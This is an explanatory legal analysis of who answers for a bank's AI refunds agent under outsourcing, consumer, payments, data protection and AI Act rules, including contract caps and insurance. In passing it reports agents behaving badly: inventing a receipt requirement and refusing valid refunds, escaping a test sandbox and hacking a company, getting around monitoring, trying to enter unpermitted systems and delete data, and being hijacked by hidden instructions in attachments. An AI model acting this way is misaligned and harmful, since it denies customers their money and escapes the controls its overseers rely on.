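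Under DORA the bank can leave this argument aside, because ongoing access to a model over the internet is a digital service. Building the agent also makes the model provider the bank's direct supplier, so the bank at least has a contract with it, but the bank takes over the vendor's job. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent is built on another company's model, the EU's AI Act regulates the model and the system built on it separately. The model provider has obligations for the model, while the system's provider and the organisation that deploys it each have obligations for the system. A bank that builds its own refunds agent would usually be both the system's provider and its deployer.

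Nannini and colleagues also conclude that an agent's provider should begin by listing what the agent does, which data and systems it touches, and whom it affects, because these determine which laws apply. An agent's internal design is a poor guide to the applicable law, since most agents are built similarly. A customer service agent that issues refunds mainly raises questions of transparency and data protection, while one that feeds into credit or insurance decisions may fall into the AI Act's high-risk category. Outsourcing law would benefit from the same approach, because it matters less to a bank's customer whether the bank reaches the model through a vendor or through its own code than whether the agent can deny her money.

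### Open weights and the missing supplier

If a bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the company that trained the model need not do anything for the bank after the download, and may not know that the bank uses it. Neither the definition of outsourcing nor DORA's definition of ICT services fits this arrangement well, because there is no service provider and no continuing service. If the bank rents the machines from a cloud host or pays another company to maintain the model, it has a supplier, but only for that service.

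The bank is responsible for such an agent in the most ordinary way, as it is for its own staff and systems. DORA's separate rules on a firm's own technology risks still apply to it in the EU. The five conditions give a mixed picture:

- The bank owes the duty, as before.
- It can record everything the agent does and test the model as much as it likes, but it may know little about how the developer trained it.
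- It has unusually good control, since nobody can update the model without its consent.
- It has virtually no recourse. Open licences commonly offer the model "as is", without any warranty, and the bank may have paid nothing for it.
- Nobody can withdraw the copy it has installed, although replacing a defective model could still be difficult.

Open weights solve some of the problems that outsourcing rules address, such as a supplier changing its product or leaving the market. But the bank alone bears the cost of any defect, and the rules on suppliers cannot help because the bank has no supplier to impose contract terms on.

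One of the main concerns in the EBA's draft is that using suppliers must not turn a financial firm into an "empty shell" that lacks the substance to remain authorised. A bank that replaced most of its staff with agents on its own machines might also have very little human expertise left, but it would not have handed the work to a supplier. A supervisor would therefore need to rely on general rules about governance and competence rather than outsourcing rules.

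### When an existing supplier adds an agent

A supplier that already handles the bank's refunds is still an outsourcing provider when it starts using an agent, so the same rules apply. But the bank may not know that the supplier is using one. Mottau and McNamara advise organisations to check whether their suppliers are already using AI without explicit contract terms governing it, and warn that older outsourcing agreements are unlikely to deal with it properly.

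SYSC 8 requires a supplier to disclose developments that may seriously affect its ability to perform the work. But a supplier that replaces forty employees with an agent may sincerely believe it has become better at the work, and so see nothing to disclose. In the Liberty case, the supplier relied too heavily on voice-analysis software, some insurance claims were not properly investigated as a result, and Liberty paid the fine. A tool that a supplier uses can therefore matter a great deal to the firm's customers, even if it isn't in the contract.

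Dunn advises firms to ask suppliers whether they use agents for tasks that people used to perform, and whether a person takes part in each case, only supervises, or is absent. If a person only supervises or is absent, she expects firms to require "circuit breakers", which stop the agent when its confidence falls below a set level or it attempts something outside its limits. These questions are useful, but a circuit breaker that depends on confidence won't stop an agent that makes a mistake with high confidence.

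How much checking is reasonable depends on what the tool does. Luke Scanlon, who co-wrote the Pinsent Masons report, says that a tool incidental to the service may need very little, while software critical to the customer's business needs much more. Suppliers have an interest in calling their agents incidental. In a second Pinsent Masons article, Dunn expects some to argue that AI is "just another element" of their technology stack and that the usual limits on liability should therefore apply. That argument is plausible for a program that corrects spelling in letters, but weak for an agent that decides whether customers get refunds.

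If the supplier's agent runs on another company's model, the supplier may itself have outsourced part of the work, or it may only have bought software. That distinction determines whether it needed the bank's written consent under SYSC 8.1.9R. The EBA's new guidelines address this more directly for critical or important functions. According to Morrison Foerster, a firm's register should include ICT subcontractors that effectively underpin a non-ICT service supporting such a function. If an outsourced refunds service of that kind depends on a foundation model, the model provider would seem to belong in the register, however the supplier describes the arrangement.

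### The American model-risk route

Regulators can also treat an AI agent in a bank as a model. Model risk is the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. American supervisors issued their main guidance on model risk in 2011. They expected banks to test a model before relying on it, have people who did not build it challenge it, and monitor how it performed afterwards. The guidance covered models a bank bought as well as those it built.

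For AI agents, this approach has an advantage over outsourcing law because it does not require a supplier. A bank that runs an agent on open weights has no supplier to supervise, but it can still test the model. The approach never fit agents perfectly, though, because the 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The refunds agent may make such estimates along the way, but its output is a payment or a refusal.

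On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced this guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to the OCC (2026), these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC rescinded the 2011 guidance, among other older documents, so banks can no longer apply it to their agents as official guidance. The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

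The exclusion has limited effect because the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank can still choose to apply the guidance's testing and monitoring methods to an agent, but it will have to work out for itself how to test a system that may take different steps each time.

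The exclusion also leaves the rest of the law unchanged. The documents the OCC lists as rescinded all concern model risk and do not include the 2023 guidance on third parties, so that guidance remains in place for now. It applies when a bank buys an agent from a vendor, when a bank connects its own agent to a provider's interface, and when a supplier adds an agent to work it already does for the bank. Consumer protection law and the duty to operate safely apply to every set-up, including the one with no supplier.

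An American bank that runs an agent on downloaded open weights is the most exposed. The guidance on third parties helps little because no third party is providing a service, and the guidance on models excludes agentic AI. The bank is still fully responsible for the refunds, but neither text sets out what a careful bank would do.

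## Does the firm answer for actions it neither ordered nor expected?

Suppose the bank tells its refunds agent to settle valid requests quickly. After a month the agent starts refusing customers who can't produce a receipt, because refusing a claim closes the case faster than investigating it. The bank's policy doesn't require receipts, and nobody at the bank or the vendor told the agent to ask for them. If a contractor's employee had done this, the bank would be responsible, but it could also have questioned her and trusted her to understand the correction. The outsourcing rule works best when the firm controls the work, and here the bank set the goal but didn't control how the agent pursued it.

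Regulators that have considered the question mostly hold the bank responsible for an AI agent's actions, even when the bank neither ordered nor expected them. They are less clear about how much care the bank must take and whether enough care would ever excuse it.

### What regulators expect of firms

The Competition and Markets Authority enforces UK consumer law across most industries. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

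In one of its examples, about refunds for returned goods, the CMA expects a business to design the agent around customers' statutory rights and the business's own terms, have someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, and quickly correct the agent's prompts or workflows if there is a problem. An agent that overlooks a shop's extended returns period makes much the same mistake as one that demands unnecessary receipts.

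The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, according to *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a summary by the law firm RPC. The guidance is also ambiguous about whether precautions affect a business's responsibility. The CMA warns that a business may break the law if it doesn't take appropriate steps to train its agent, or doesn't check that its supplier has, which implies that taking those steps could affect whether it is responsible. But the CMA also says that the business will be responsible "if an AI agent does something illegal", without mentioning any steps.

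The CMA wrote its guidance after four UK regulators, including the FCA, asked for views on agents through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in late 2025. According to TLT's *Agentic AI CMA publishes guidance on consumer law and DMCCA risks*, this call for views quickly informed the CMA's work. The FCA has been slower. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues found that the FCA and the other regulators they studied had not gone beyond research papers and consultations on autonomous AI.

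The FCA has a set of recommendations, which its board commissioned but has not yet turned into policy. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, considers how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and concludes that the present rules are sound. Firms remain responsible for the outcomes they deliver, including those that involve AI. Mills describes five roles that people may have as AI does more of the work. They can operate it as a tool, collaborate with it, consult it before deciding, approve the actions it prepares, or observe while it acts within agreed limits. For example, a bank employee is an approver if she approves each refund, but an observer if the agent pays refunds by itself and she watches the results.

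Mills finds that the rules on senior managers' personal accountability work well as long as AI only assists or recommends, and come under the most pressure when people only observe. He warns that the regulator may not be able to identify "a de facto responsible party", or that responsible individuals may not be able to exercise meaningful control. Reed and colleagues cite this passage to show that delegating work to agents may leave nobody accountable. The passage makes a narrower point, because it comes from a discussion of named managers, and Mills rates accountability as clear but harder to exercise even when people only observe. The bank would still be responsible for the missing refunds, but it might have no manager who could realistically have prevented the problem.

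In the United States, the model-risk guidance of April 2026 excluded agents, which left banks with little official advice on how to control them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" means AI, a usage the OCC took from a recent executive order, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

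The framework's six parts cover an AI system's purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The part on purpose is the most useful for the refunds agent. Before launch, and again after any material change, a bank may write down what the agent is for, what it must not do, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review its work or suspend the agent. The OCC also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene in practice. How much human involvement a use needs depends on factors such as its consequences, the agent's autonomy and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

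The framework contains no enforceable standards and, as Morrison Foerster explains, creates no supervisory expectations, which is why it lists what a bank "may" do. But the OCC states that AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations. An American bank therefore now has a reasonable checklist, but following it doesn't guarantee that the bank has met its duties, and ignoring it is not in itself a breach.

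The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. Its 12 recommended practices are voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents after a consultation. The FSB now recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

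The FSB also removed a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now advises them to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This advice is consistent with the CMA's comparison of agents to employees, which concerns who is responsible for a mistake. The FSB is addressing how to prevent mistakes, and a manager who supervises an agent as she would a new recruit may look for the wrong ones.

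### Lawyers and the outsourcing comparison

The American legal profession has drawn on its outsourcing rules more openly than most financial regulators have. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) discusses how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. It is advisory, since each state regulates its own lawyers. Its discussion of suppliers relies on the ABA ethics committee's earlier opinions on outsourcing and cloud computing. The committee had advised that lawyers who outsource work should check the supplier's credentials and security policies and obtain confidentiality agreements, and it found this advice instructive for AI tools that handle clients' information.

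The committee used outsourcing rules to govern dealings with the vendor, but for the quality of the work it relied mainly on the lawyer's own duty of competence. Under that duty, a lawyer must verify the tool's output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task, and may not leave matters of professional judgment to the tool alone.

That division makes sense for a tool that drafts a contract, because the lawyer can read the draft before sending it. It is less helpful for an agent that acts without showing anybody a draft. A bank employee could check every refund before the agent pays it, but then the agent would no longer be acting on its own.

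### When firms blame the system

Air Canada made an unusually bold argument that it wasn't responsible for its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to give it to him.

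In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

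The decision sets no binding precedent, and the chatbot only gave advice, whereas the refunds agent moves money. The case is still relevant because the tribunal did not impose strict liability. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so the outcome depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal found that it had not. Air Canada had given it no information about the nature of the chatbot. A rule that excuses careful firms is little help to a firm that can't show what precautions it took.

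The Dutch benefits scandal was far more serious. The tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and it recovered money from them in ways that did lasting damage. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority blamed a poorly understood model and argued that it had not discriminated unlawfully because no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument. An organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output is responsible for the result.

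Both people and the model shaped the outcome in this case. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, without any explanation of the scores. People also set the harsh recovery policy. The case is good evidence that an organisation is still responsible when it relies on a model it doesn't understand, but weaker evidence about responsibility when a system acts in a way nobody could have expected.

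The same is true of another example that Reed and colleagues use. Data protection regulators in France, the UK, Italy and Greece held Clearview AI responsible for software that had automatically collected more than three billion images of faces, but Clearview wanted the software to collect them.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil claims from arguing that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system. If the refunds agent wrongly emptied a Californian customer's account, the rule would apply to the bank, the vendor and the model provider.

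The bill does less than its wording first suggests, because it preserves other defences. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The bank could not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that the vendor was mostly to blame. In a negligence claim, it could also argue that no careful bank would have foreseen what the agent would do, which sounds rather like the forbidden argument.

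### Duties to achieve an outcome and duties of care

Whether foresight matters depends on what the law requires of the firm. Reed and colleagues analyse this in four steps:

1. Some duties require a firm to achieve an outcome. The firm has either achieved it or not, and in theory the reason for a failure is irrelevant, so the agent's autonomy is no excuse.
2. Other duties require a firm to take care. Whether the firm has breached them depends on which risks it could foresee and what precautions it took. An unpredictable agent makes both questions harder to answer.
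3. Regulators soften the duties to achieve an outcome. They publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies state or imply that a firm that followed it will only have to put matters right for the future. Much of what they ask for is good governance, which can reduce risk but never remove it, so they find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure.
4. In practice, firms therefore have to meet a standard of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but some way short of an absolute duty.

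Reed and colleagues' clearest example of a duty to achieve an outcome comes from data protection law. Under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for complying with the law's principles and must demonstrate that it complies. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing an agent is itself a decision about how to process the data, so the organisation can't separate the agent's choices from its own.

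The refunds agent's work falls under both kinds of duty. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of it, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. If a shop takes two payments and the customer authorised only one, the other is arguably unauthorised. If the agent wrongly refuses the refund, the bank breaches this duty, however well it tested the agent. The FCA's complaints rules, by contrast, require the bank to investigate complaints competently, diligently and impartially, so whether it complied depends on how it investigated.

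| What the agent does | Duty to refund by the deadline | Duty to take care |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses valid requests that lack a receipt | Breached when the deadline passes | Depends on whether the bank tested the agent and reviewed its refusals |
| Sends a refund to the wrong account | Still unmet, because the right customer has no money | Depends on the bank's checks on account details |
| Pays a fraudster because of instructions hidden in an attachment | Unaffected, unless the money came from another customer's account | Hard to excuse, because the weakness is well known |
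| Gets around a technical limit that had passed careful tests | Breached if a customer's refund is late as a result | The bank may well have taken enough care |

Even the duty to refund isn't quite absolute. The 2017 regulations excuse a breach caused by "abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances" beyond the bank's control, if the bank could not have avoided the consequences despite all its efforts. A bank might argue that an agent's strange behaviour falls within this exception. The argument would probably fail, because the bank put the agent in charge of refunds, and the FSB has publicly warned that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways, so such a mistake is hardly abnormal.

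The same warning weakens the bank's position under a duty of care. In negligence, usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable. Similarly, even if the bank could not have predicted the demand for receipts, it could easily have predicted that an agent under pressure to close cases might refuse some customers wrongly.

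Tests inside firms are making such harms easier to foresee. DIGIT describes a case study from the FSB's report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. A firm that skips such tests will struggle to argue that nobody could have known.

Reed and colleagues are only partly right to describe UK financial regulation as based on outcomes. The FCA's high-level principles include duties to act with due skill, care and diligence and to take reasonable care to organise the business. Even the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, holds them to the standard of a prudent firm. Much of the due diligence standard was therefore in the rules from the start, before any regulator softened them.

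Their account of enforcement is more convincing because it fits the fines on Liberty and TSB, which were for poor oversight of suppliers. The leniency they describe mainly affects penalties, though. A regulator may decide not to fine a careful bank for an isolated failure, but the customer is still entitled to her refund. If refunds and fines are treated separately, the bank can owe the refund whatever the cause, while the size of any fine depends on how careful the bank was.

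Reed and colleagues also identify a perverse incentive to monitor agents less. Close monitoring produces detailed evidence of what went wrong, while a firm that barely monitors its agent can plausibly plead ignorance. This danger is real where liability depends on what the firm knew, but smaller where the law requires monitoring, because failing to monitor is then a breach. Under a duty to achieve an outcome, ignorance is no defence.

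Microsoft, which sells AI and cloud services to financial firms, funded their research. Their main proposal would bring suppliers like Microsoft further into regulation, which doesn't seem to favour the funder. Their claim that firms answer for risks they cannot understand or control is more convenient for a company that sells agents, since customers are more likely to buy if they expect regulators to be sympathetic. The rules and the fines mostly support the legal argument.

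### Control over an agent nobody can predict

It seems unfair to punish a bank for something it could not control. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why an agent is harder to control than an employee. It may confuse correlation with causation, and its attitude to risk may differ from the bank's. Its behaviour can also drift as it works, so a test before launch may be out of date within months. Finally, its explanations of its own decisions are unreliable. An employee who asked for unnecessary receipts could usually explain why, and her manager could correct the misunderstanding. An agent will give a plausible explanation, but that explanation may be unrelated to the real cause.

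The usual reply is that the bank chose to use the agent and decided what it could do. This reply is stronger than it sounds because a bank can limit an agent's behaviour without predicting it. Suppose the agent can make at most 2,000 payments a day, and the payments tool rejects any above £250. The bank doesn't know which payments will be wrong, but it knows they can't total more than £500,000 a day. If an employee must approve every payment above £50, the agent can pay out at most £100,000 a day without approval.

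The payments tool itself has to enforce the limits. If the agent's instructions merely tell it not to pay more than £250, the agent may misread them or a fraudster may persuade it to make an exception. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough, and that the firm must use technical means to restrict what the agent can do.

Payment limits do not, however, help customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, so the bank also has to check refusals. If 5% of refusals are wrong, an employee who checks 100 at random has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only 0.5% are wrong, the chance falls to about 39%. The bank would soon discover a widespread demand for receipts, but it could miss a rare mistake for months. To find rare mistakes, it depends more on customers complaining and on somebody other than the agent reading the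 complaints.

These measures let the bank control how large a failure gets and how long it lasts, which is enough to justify holding it responsible for most of what the agent does within its permissions. If a firm gives an agent unlimited access to its accounts, the agent's unpredictability is a poor excuse, because it was a reason to limit that access.

The reply is weaker when the agent breaks through the limits. In July 2026, according to The Express Tribune, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reed and colleagues warn that training may reward agents for getting around monitoring and safeguards that block their goals. If a model's developer cannot contain its own agent, a bank that set sensible permissions can hardly be at fault merely because the agent got past them. The bank should still repay its customers, who had even less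 control. But a heavy fine would do little to improve the bank's behaviour and would not penalise the companies best able to fix the model.

Between these extremes, it is often unclear how many precautions are enough. Respondents to the Mills Review asked for clearer guidance on the reasonable steps that senior managers should take. This is a fair request, but a bank that has completed every item on a detailed official list may stop looking for problems that aren't on it. Reed and colleagues make a similar criticism of the AI Act, which they say encourages firms to tick boxes.

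### Should an agent have to perform as well as a human?

A duty of care needs a standard to measure conduct against. For people, the standard is what other competent people would have done, which judges can assess by imagining themselves in the defendant's position or hearing evidence from others in the same profession. They cannot do this for an AI system. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators should, for now, require an agent to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation.

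The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides a UK precedent for using a human standard. It requires the government to set safety principles for self-driving vehicles with a view to making them at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A human standard is also practical for a refunds agent, because banks already know how to judge refund decisions. An experienced complaints handler could see at once from the receipts case that no competent colleague would have refused those customers. Reed and colleagues add that the standard leaves a firm's risk roughly unchanged, because firms already accept that an employee may go rogue.

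The proposal leaves open which human to use as the standard. The Automated Vehicles Act specifies a careful and competent driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. A bank would want its AI agent compared with its ordinary staff, including those who are tired or new, while its customers would want it compared with the bank's best complaints handler.

It also matters whether the comparison covers each decision or the agent's overall record. Suppose 20 employees handle 10,000 requests a month and get 2% of them wrong, making 200 mistakes scattered more or less at random among customers. An agent that gets 1% wrong makes only 100 mistakes, but all of them could be refusals of customers who recently changed their surnames, most of whom are likely to be women. It might be that no competent employee would have made any of those mistakes, and together they could raise a question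 of discrimination. A single employee who made the same kind of mistake would have affected about five customers a month.

A regulator could reasonably require both a good overall record and the absence of large clusters of similar mistakes, because this agent would pass a standard based only on averages, and nearly any agent would eventually fail one based only on individual decisions. The FSB's retreat from "synthetic employees" is consistent with this approach. Firms can demand results as good as an employee's without assuming that agents fail as employees do. Hidden instructions in an attachment would fool very few complaints handlers, so a test that covers only ordinary human mistakes would not check whether they fool an agent.

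Reed and colleagues accept that the human standard is temporary and expect regulators to raise it as AI improves. They also allow a lower standard where AI supplies something scarce, such as a medical diagnosis that would otherwise take months. Refunds are not scarce in that sense, since a bank can hire more people to handle them.

The standard makes no difference to duties to achieve an outcome, because a late refund breaches the duty even if a human would have taken longer. For duties of care, the standard will be easiest to apply in the next few years, while banks still employ people who do the same work as their agents.

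## Can the model provider be made to answer?

Once the bank has repaid the customers its refunds agent harmed, it will want somebody else to share the cost. If the mistake began in the foundation model, the model provider may have been the company best able to prevent it, and it probably has more money than the agent vendor. But the bank has no contract with the model provider. It can claim against the vendor, and the vendor can then claim against the model provider, though each contract limits how much can be recovered.

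### What the contracts allow

Customers usually bear the risk of what an AI agent does, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026). The law firm describes several common terms in technology contracts that produce this result:

- The supplier provides the software "as is" and disclaims responsibility for its accuracy, reliability and fitness for purpose. Many suppliers also tell customers not to rely on the output, which for an agent includes its actions.
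- The supplier excludes liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect or consequential losses.
- The supplier caps its total liability at the fees the customer has paid.
- The supplier may offer an indemnity, but normally only for claims that the product infringes somebody's intellectual property. It rarely covers harm that an agent does to other people.
- The customer takes full responsibility for complying with the law.

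Together these terms restrict what the bank can recover more than the cap alone does. If the vendor promised nothing about the agent's accuracy, a wrong refund may not breach the contract, in which case the bank has no claim under it. If there is a breach, the vendor may argue that the redress the bank paid its customers is an indirect loss. English law treats a loss as direct if it flows naturally from the breach. Redress for misdirected refunds probably qualifies, because the agent's only job is to pay refunds. The bank is less likely to recover the profits it loses when annoyed customers leave, because vendors usually exclude lost profits expressly.

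Clifford Chance sees a contradiction in making the customer absorb the consequences when an agent's behaviour breaks the law, since the supplier largely controls that behaviour within the permissions the customer sets. This affects banks more than most customers, because the outsourcing rule stops them from passing their regulatory responsibility to anyone else.

In 2025, the standard business terms of the model providers OpenAI and Anthropic both limited liability to the fees paid over the previous twelve months and excluded indirect losses. Each company promised to defend business customers against certain intellectual property claims, but neither made a comparable promise about an agent's mistakes. In its separate terms for individual users of the Claude app, Anthropic warns that an agent's actions "may not be error free", according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks terms of service.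 ConductAtlas interprets those terms as leaving users responsible for all the consequences of an agent's actions.

Clifford Chance thinks that customers who pay substantial sums may obtain higher liability caps, wider indemnities and warranties written for AI, though buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not. It expects suppliers to concede more over time, as they did with earlier software sold over the internet. The bank may be important enough to its vendor to negotiate better terms, but the vendor's £120,000 a year gives it little bargaining power with a large model provider.

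### Will the caps hold?

Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that the caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It adds that the law has not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, or when they bind the organisation that deployed the agent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), based on a copy seen before the public filing, reports that Anthropic expects that both customers and users may bring claims.

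The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is good evidence that a leading model provider doesn't regard its contracts as a complete defence, though it isn't an admission. Companies list many risks because investors may sue over the ones they leave out, and Anthropic listed more than most. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the filing of Anthropic's rival SpaceX.

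English courts can strike down some caps. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms must be reasonable. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated the local population, so the council set its tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the supplier's £100,000 cap on liability was unreasonable. The supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance, and the council had been in a weak position to negotiate.

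A bank would find it harder to argue that it was the weaker party. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the same court upheld a term capping a software supplier's liability at the contract price, because experienced businesses of similar bargaining power had agreed to it and could judge the risk. The 1977 Act also generally doesn't apply if foreign law, such as California's, governs the contract.

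### Who bears an £8 million loss?

Suppose the refunds agent sends thousands of payments to the wrong accounts, and fixing this costs the bank £8 million. Suppose also that the bank can prove a breach of contract, that no exclusion applies, and that each contract caps liability at one year's fees, which are £600,000 for the vendor and £120,000 for the model provider.

| Company | Pays | Recovers | Bears | Share of the loss |
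|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | £8,000,000 | £600,000 | £7,400,000 | 92.5% |
| Agent vendor | £600,000 | £120,000 | £480,000 | 6% |
| Model provider | £120,000 | Nothing | £120,000 | 1.5% |

These shares depend on the fees, not on fault. They would be the same even if a model defect the provider knew about caused the whole loss, unless the contract or the law lifts the cap for serious misconduct. The assumptions also favour the bank, which would bear all £8 million if the vendor successfully relied on its "as is" term.

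Raising the vendor's cap helps the bank but doesn't make the model provider pay more. With a cap of five years' fees, the vendor would owe the bank £3 million and the bank would bear the other £5 million. The model provider would still pay only £120,000, so the vendor would bear £2.88 million. That is six years of the vendor's income from this contract after paying for the model, and it might bankrupt a small vendor. The bank could recover the whole loss only if the vendor's cap were more than 13 years' fees and the vendor had enough money to pay. The vendor could pass the whole loss on only if the model provider's cap were nearly 67 years' fees.

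The bank could instead build the agent itself and contract directly with the model provider. But if it paid the same £120,000 a year under the same kind of cap, it could recover only £120,000 and would bear 98.5% of the loss.

Limits on the agent can be worth more than any of these claims. An agent limited to £500,000 of payments a day would need at least 16 days to make £8 million of wrong payments, and a bank that noticed on the second day would lose at most £1 million. Clifford Chance advises customers with weak contractual protection to consider keeping high-stakes decisions away from the agent, and to require human review of important actions.

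### Insurance and the new AI exclusions

Insurance can shift more of the loss than a better contract can. If the bank has a policy that pays up to £5 million for losses above £1 million, it could recover £5 million of the remaining £7.4 million and bear £2.4 million itself. The insurer could then take over the bank's claim against the vendor, but the same cap would limit what it could recover.

It isn't always obvious which insurance policy should pay. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* sorts examples of losses by type of insurance. In one example, two agents exchange information on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and one reveals its owner's work for clients. The society lists this loss under both professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a business's services, and cyber insurance. A loss caused by the refunds agent could be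 just as hard to classify. It looks like a cyberattack if a fraudster hides instructions in an attachment, but like a professional mistake if the agent misreads the refund policy.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so the exclusions would hardly affect cover for the bank's financial loss. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies. It would matter more, because it removes cover for almost any claim connected with the use of AI. Other insurers see an opportunity in covering AI failures, and the start-up Armilla began selling such cover through the Lloyd's of London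 market in 2025.

The FCA forbids firms from insuring against its fines, so the bank would have to pay a fine like Liberty's itself, whatever insurance it had bought.

### Data protection law

A contractual cap on liability binds only the companies that agreed to it, not customers or regulators. A law that gives them rights against suppliers could therefore let them take action directly against the model provider.

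The GDPR, which the UK has largely kept, makes the model provider answerable to some extent. The bank would normally be the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and the vendor a processor, which processes the data on the bank's behalf. The model provider is usually a further processor, since customers' messages pass through its computers. The vendor needs the bank's authorisation to use the model provider, and remains fully liable to the bank if the provider fails in its data protection duties.

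Processors have their own duties to follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data secure and report breaches to the controller. Regulators can fine them if they fail to do so. In March 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Advanced Computer Software Group, an IT supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million for security failings that put the data of 79,404 people at risk. This was the first time the regulator had fined a processor, although it had been able to do so for years.

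Individuals can also claim compensation from a processor, but only if it has breached a duty the law places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. If several companies are responsible for the same damage, each may have to pay the victim in full, and can then recover the others' shares from them. A bank's customer could therefore claim her whole loss from a model provider that was only partly to blame, and the provider could not rely on a liability cap in a contract she never signed.

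Whether this helps depends on what went wrong. If hidden instructions cause the agent to reveal one customer's account details to another, the vendor or the model provider may have failed to keep the data secure. If the agent refuses refunds to people without receipts, the problem is fairness, which is the controller's duty. A customer might argue that when an agent invents a rule, both the agent and the supplier running it have departed from the bank's instructions. This argument is weak because the bank told the agent to settle valid requests and left it to decide how.

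### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties along the same chain, but it covers safety and transparency, not compensation. The provider of a foundation model must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

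The vendor, as the provider of the AI system, must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. It has much heavier duties if the system is high-risk, including risk management, testing and a design that allows human oversight. A bank that deploys a high-risk system must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. The duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The refunds agent is probably not high-risk, so the delay hardly matters to it.

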